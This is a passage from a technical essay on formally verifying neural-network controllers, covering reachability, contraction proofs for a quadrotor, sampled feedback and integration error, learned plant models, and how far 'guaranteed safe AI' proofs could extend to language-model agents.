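The two forms are equivalent, but the expanded one repeats Θ in every term, which makes the dependency problem worse. The earlier example by Harapanahalli and colleagues had Θ in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5. The expanded form gave the range [−5.75, 1.5], while the factored form, doubled to match, gave [−5, 0]. For the expanded form to reach 1.5, Θ would have to equal 1 in the terms with J and 0.5 in the terms with Θ̇ at the same time.

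In the factored form, Θ(J + c) is at most 1.5 and Θ̇ is at most −1.5, so their sum is at most 0. Multiplying the sum by the positive factor Θ keeps it at most 0, which proves contraction.

With ten states, the factored expression becomes a 10 × 10 matrix G, and the condition requires vᵀGv ≤ 0 for every vector v. Interval bounds give a range for each of the 100 entries. Checking every combination of upper and lower bounds would require checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, or about 10³⁰.

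A 1994 theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The entry in row i and column j contributes Gᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ to the total, so its worst value is the upper end of its range if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign and the lower end if they have opposite signs. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs of the ten components of v. Davydov's earlier *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) used a faster test that can reject a valid matrix even when every entry is exact. Rohn's test gives the exact worst case for the computed ranges, but the number of matrices to check doubles with each extra state. For the 56 states of the largest invariance platoon, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁶.

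The controller and the metric each used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training began on a region 1% of the final width and expanded it in steps, splitting each region into 100 parts by roll and pitch. Training took 644 s on a desktop computer, including 62 s of compilation. The final region covers positions within 10 units of the centre along each axis, speeds up to 5 along each axis, and roll and pitch up to π/8, or 22.5°.

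### What the quadrotor proof leaves out

Contraction is proved at every point in the region, but the region is not proved forward invariant, so a flight may leave it, and the proof does not apply outside it. Even if two flights both stay inside, their convergence is guaranteed only if the shortest path between them does too. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, makes the same point about connecting paths and notes that a convex forward invariant region would be enough.

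In simulations from 100 random starts in the region, some flights left it. The controller brought them back to the planned path, but the only evidence for this recovery is from simulation. The proof also doesn't limit the commands, although real motors have limits. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both invariance and bounded commands as future work.

They do give a guarantee if the system starts close enough to the planned path. For example, when the plan is to hover at the centre of the region, the nearest limits are those on roll and pitch, at π/8 ≈ 0.39, so a ball around the hover state fits inside the region if its radius is below 0.39.

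The starting distance must be smaller still. In the learned metric, a gap can measure anywhere from 1 to √50 times its ordinary length. A flight that starts close in ordinary distance could therefore be far away in the metric, and later drift out to a larger ordinary distance as its metric distance shrinks. To rule this out, the starting radius must be below

π/8 × √(1/50) ≈ 0.055.

This figure combines position, velocity, thrust and angle errors in mixed units. If lengths are in metres, it allows about 5.5 cm of position error alone, or about 3° of tilt alone, in a region 20 m wide. From such a start, the quadrotor stays near hover for all future time and converges to it, provided the model is exact and the motors can deliver the commands.

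The true safe radius may be larger, because the factor √50 is a worst case that the metric may not reach. Finding the exact tube around the path would mean computing shortest paths in the learned metric, which is difficult in ten dimensions.

### The objection to finite-time proofs

Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that closed-loop verification tools are of limited use because they cover only finite time. In practice, over-approximation restricts them to seconds, too short to draw conclusions about a flight of several hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) add in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a car's cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

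The objection applies to the reachability results. The 200-state proof covered 1.5 s, and no tool in the 2026 competition could complete the full 40 s docking task. It does not apply to the proofs for the segway and the invariance platoon, which have no time limit but cover only starts inside the certified set. A finite-time proof can extend the guarantee to starts outside that set. If it shows that the system enters an invariant set by time T and is safe until then, the system is safe forever.

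Teuber and colleagues prove safety for infinite time in a different way. They use a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with physical systems, shows that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. They then have to prove that the network always obeys it, which does not require propagating sets of states through time. They used this method to prove infinite-time safety for some scenarios in an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. In other scenarios, they found regions where the network broke the rule.

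This route requires a proven envelope. Engineers can use existing safety proofs for cruise control and collision avoidance. Polytope training requires only a candidate shape, not a proof, but it is not guaranteed to find a controller that makes the shape invariant.

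## What must be known beforehand, and what carries over to other AI systems

Every proof so far is about a set of equations, and it applies to a real machine only as far as the equations describe it. One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows that a small difference in the equations can reverse a verdict.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

The benchmark is an inverted pendulum with a motor at its pivot. It starts leaning 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The network must bring the angle into the range from 0 to 1 within half a second, then keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does. immrax reported a violation, along with a simulated run from the largest starting angle and velocity that was still outside the range after 0.5 s.

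The tools analysed different closed loops. In the benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 s and holds its command until the next reading, but immrax supports only continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues note that this difference can change the outcome.

A simpler system, ẋ = u with the controller u = −2x and x = 1 at the start, shows how both verdicts can be right. The requirement is that x be at most 0.36 from t = 0.5 onwards. With continuous feedback, x is e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 at t = 0.5, which violates the requirement. If the controller instead reads x every 0.05 s and holds its command between readings, x falls by exactly 10% in each interval and reaches 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 after ten intervals, which satisfies it. The held command is stronger because it is based on an earlier, larger value of x.

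Holding the command between readings can also make a safe system unsafe. With u = −50x, continuous feedback brings x to zero almost at once. The sampled version multiplies x by 1 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.5 at every reading, so x swings back and forth by growing amounts. A proof for continuous feedback therefore doesn't cover a digital controller unless it also allows for the delay. This caveat applies to everything immrax verified in the competition.

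One way to allow for the delay is to treat the difference between the held command and the current one as a disturbance. In the first example, x moves by at most 0.1 between readings, so the held command differs from −2x by at most 0.2. With a disturbance of that size, the bounds on x at t = 0.5 are 0.305 and 0.431. These bounds contain the results of both loops but are too wide to prove the requirement.

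The restriction comes from immrax's current form, not from embedding systems in general. In their 2023 partitioning paper, Harapanahalli and colleagues directly analysed a sampled system, a mass whose network controller acts once per time unit. They computed tighter sets than the rival methods did, in less time.

A second immrax result, on controlling the attitude of a rotating body, is unclear. The competition report's results table marks the benchmark as falsified, but its text says the immrax team was "able to verify" it. The report does not explain the discrepancy. The other three tools verified the benchmark with sampled feedback.

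### What the proofs take as given

The engineer must supply the equations of motion and a bound on every disturbance. If a gust exceeds the bound, the theorem no longer applies.

Errors in the equations can count as disturbances too. For the segway, Harapanahalli and Coogan let each of the model's 11 parameters vary independently by up to 2% from its nominal value, including during a run. This covers wrong parameter values but not missing terms. If the wheels can slip and the equations have no term for slipping, changing the parameters by 2% may not reproduce the effect.

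The proofs also assume that the network receives the true state, or exact functions of it such as the distance between two vehicles. They are easy to extend to small sensor errors. In the earlier mass example, with the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, if each reading is off by at most e, the command changes by at most 5e. The outward speed on the hexagon's top face was at most −1, so it is now at most −1 + 5e. On the slanted face it is at most −2 + 5e, and on the right face it does not depend on the command. The hexagon therefore stays forward invariant for sensor errors up to 0.2, a fifth of its half-width.

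A camera is much harder to include. The proof would need a bound on every image the camera could produce in each state, under any lighting and with any objects in view, and known physics gives no compact formula for such a bound.

The Euler steps that advance the embedding system also introduce error. Suppose the upper corner of a box starts at x = 1 and follows ẋ = x. An Euler step of 0.1 uses the initial rate for the whole step and gives 1.1, but the exact value is about 1.1052. The computed box is too small, so it would appear to miss an obstacle at 1.103 that the system actually hits.

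Validated integration adds a bound on this error:

1. Guess a range that contains x throughout the step, say [1, 1.2].
2. Check the guess. If x stays in that range, its rate is at most 1.2, so x rises by at most 0.12 and stays inside. For this equation, a standard theorem then guarantees that the guess is correct.
3. Bound the term that Euler's method leaves out, which is half the squared step times the second derivative. Here the second derivative equals x, so the term lies between 0.005 and 0.006.

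The result is [1.105, 1.106], which contains the exact value. Taylor models extend this idea to higher-order polynomials and whole sets of starting states. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use them. Sasaki and colleagues describe JuliaReach's integrator as sound.

The group's experiments have relied on small steps instead. Harapanahalli and Coogan used Euler steps of 0.001 in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024). In the example above, steps of that size give 2.7169 at t = 1, where the exact value is 2.7183. The error is tiny but still on the unsafe side. The abstract of the *immrax* tool paper (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) lists speed, use of graphics processors and automatic differentiation as features, but not validated integration. The competition report doesn't mention a bound on immrax's step error either. Without such a bound,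 a reachability result from immrax is a proof only up to the integration error. The invariance proofs avoid this problem because they take no time steps.

### Learning the missing part of the plant

Coogan has also worked on plants whose equations are partly unknown. In *Efficient Learning of Hyperrectangular Invariant Sets using Gaussian Processes*, Cao, Bloch and Coogan (2022) split the plant into a known part and an unknown function g of the state, such as the wind force at each position. They assume that g is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses the process's kernel, which determines how closely the values of g at neighbouring points are related.

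Measurements then narrow the distribution. Suppose the standard deviation of g is 1 everywhere at first and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.1. One measurement reduces the standard deviation at that point to 0.30. The reduction is smaller at points further away, and there is hardly any where the kernel gives almost no correlation with the measured point. The method takes the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation as bounds on g, and the embedding system uses them like disturbance bounds.

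The resulting reachable and invariant sets are correct with probability at least 1 − η, where the engineer chooses η, but this guarantee depends on the Gaussian-process assumption. For example, if the kernel describes only smooth changes and the road changes abruptly from dry asphalt to ice, the true error rate could be far higher than η.

Cao and colleagues simulated a car that brakes and turns for 1.6 s on an icy road. The car measures the effect of the ice every 0.1 s. After 0.3 s the computed set was much tighter, and each update took about 0.02 s. However, the example used bounds of three standard deviations instead of the multiple from their theorem. For one unknown function and a 95% guarantee, the first term of the theorem's formula alone gives 3.6 standard deviations at the third update, and a second term usually increases this. The simulation shows that the method is fast and that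 it learns, but the theorem's 95% guarantee doesn't apply to the sets computed in the simulation.

In *Safe Control of Partially Unknown Systems Leveraging Efficient Reachability*, a doctoral thesis that Coogan supervised, Cao (2025) uses these sets to steer vehicles while they are still learning. One controller approaches its goal only while it can still return to a region known to be safe. Another experiment shows the danger of choosing bounds that are too narrow. In 1,000 simulated runs of a car, a "reckless" strategy reached the goal most often but was also the only one that hit the obstacle.

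Other groups make similar trade-offs. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) builds its reachable set from a finite number of functions sampled from the Gaussian process. Its guarantee is also probabilistic and assumes that the unknown function is regular enough for the chosen kernel.

A neural network can also model the unknown part of a system. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) combine known equations with a network that has learned the remainder. They look for the largest set in which every state has some allowed command that keeps the system inside. Their method covers the state space with boxes, bounds the network's output on each box, and reduces the infinite choice of commands to a finite number of cases. It found such sets for two systems with two state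 variables each, a car keeping its lane and an object moving through turbulent flow.

The proof applies to the learned model, which may differ from the real plant. In the lane-keeping example, a network with 12 hidden neurons replaced all the equations, and its mean squared error on test data was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. With that average, one in every 20,000 outputs could still be off by 0.1, which is large for states that range only from −0.75 to 0.75. Ye and colleagues leave approximation errors and robustness to uncertainty for future work.

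A proof that includes the error needs a bound on how large the error can be. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, show how such a bound could be used in the proof. Their network approximates a controller instead of a plant. They assume that its error never exceeds M, calculate how far the approximate and true trajectories can drift apart, and enlarge the reachable set by that distance.

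If the error changes the state's rate of change by at most M, and nearby trajectories separate at rate c, the drift after time t is at most

M(e^(ct) − 1)/c.

With M = 0.01 and c = 1, this is 1.47 after five seconds. With c = −1, meaning that trajectories approach each other, it never reaches 0.01. The same calculation would work for a learned plant, but it requires a value for M. For a real plant, measurements at a finite number of states can't determine that value without an assumption about the states in between.

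### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of reasoning for AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Coogan's controllers fit this scheme closely. The plant's equations and disturbance bounds are the world model, the unsafe region gives the specification, and the embedding system with CROWN is the verifier.

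Dickson (2024) sets out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the model is accurate. The most worrying threats from AI involve things like human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about starting conditions, which are often impossible to measure.

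Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model. They argue that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will operate. Control engineering supports this argument for narrow tasks. A vehicle model can leave out how the engine works if the disturbance bound covers the engine's effect on acceleration, and using a box of starting states removes the need to measure the starting state exactly. The argument is weaker for an AI system with an open-ended task, because nobody knows in advance which details matter.

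A quadrotor's state is ten or twelve numbers, and any value between two speeds is also a speed. The state of a language-model agent that handles a company's email and payments includes its text, the company's files and the people it writes to. Text has no useful equivalent of a box. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, but most points in a box of such numbers correspond to no text.

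The agent's surroundings also have no known equations of motion. A verifier could produce a valid result by allowing for every possible reply to an email, but that result would probably prove almost nothing. The crudest analysis of the two-state example was similar: it assumed the controller could issue any command in its range, and it could not certify a single box.

Harm is easy to define for a car that must keep its distance. Some rules for the agent, such as a limit on payments, are just as clear, but nobody has a formula that separates a misleading email from an honest one in every context.

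Network size is also an obstacle. The competition's networks had at most a thousand neurons. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, each of which represents a word or word fragment with 12,288 numbers. If CROWN's computation grew as it does for simple networks, analysing GPT-3 would take about four billion times as long as analysing the platoon leader's network, which has two layers of 100 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues note that CROWN-type bounds can scale to very large networks, and that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop. Even a faster verifier would not supply the missing model or specification.

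A more practical option is to verify a small program that stands between the agent and the bank. A proof that the program blocks every payment above a limit holds whatever the agent writes. Teuber and colleagues' control envelopes likewise separate the rule for safe commands from the network that chooses them. But the program can enforce only rules that someone can state precisely, and it would let through a fraudulent email that involves no payment.

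Proofs about programs are well established but take a lot of work. Such a proof can show that a program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts about 20 person-years. AI systems that write machine-checkable proofs could greatly reduce this work.

These proofs are about the code itself. Programming languages and processors have defined rules, so the verifier doesn't need to discover equations of motion by experiment, although a hardware fault can still break those rules. Even a proof written by a neural network is about the program, not the network. Making software proofs easier to produce would therefore do little to answer Dickson's objections about modelling the world, but it would make verifying the software that limits what an agent can do more realistic.

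The group's methods suit learned controllers in vehicles and robots, where engineers have equations they trust, sensors that measure the state, and small networks. The reachability theorem does not depend on how the network acquired its weights, so a larger AI system, such as a language model, could design the controller and the verifier would check the result. In a household robot, a language model might choose where to go while a small network keeps the robot upright. An interval proof could show that the robot won't fall over on the way, but it would not show that the language model chose the right destination.
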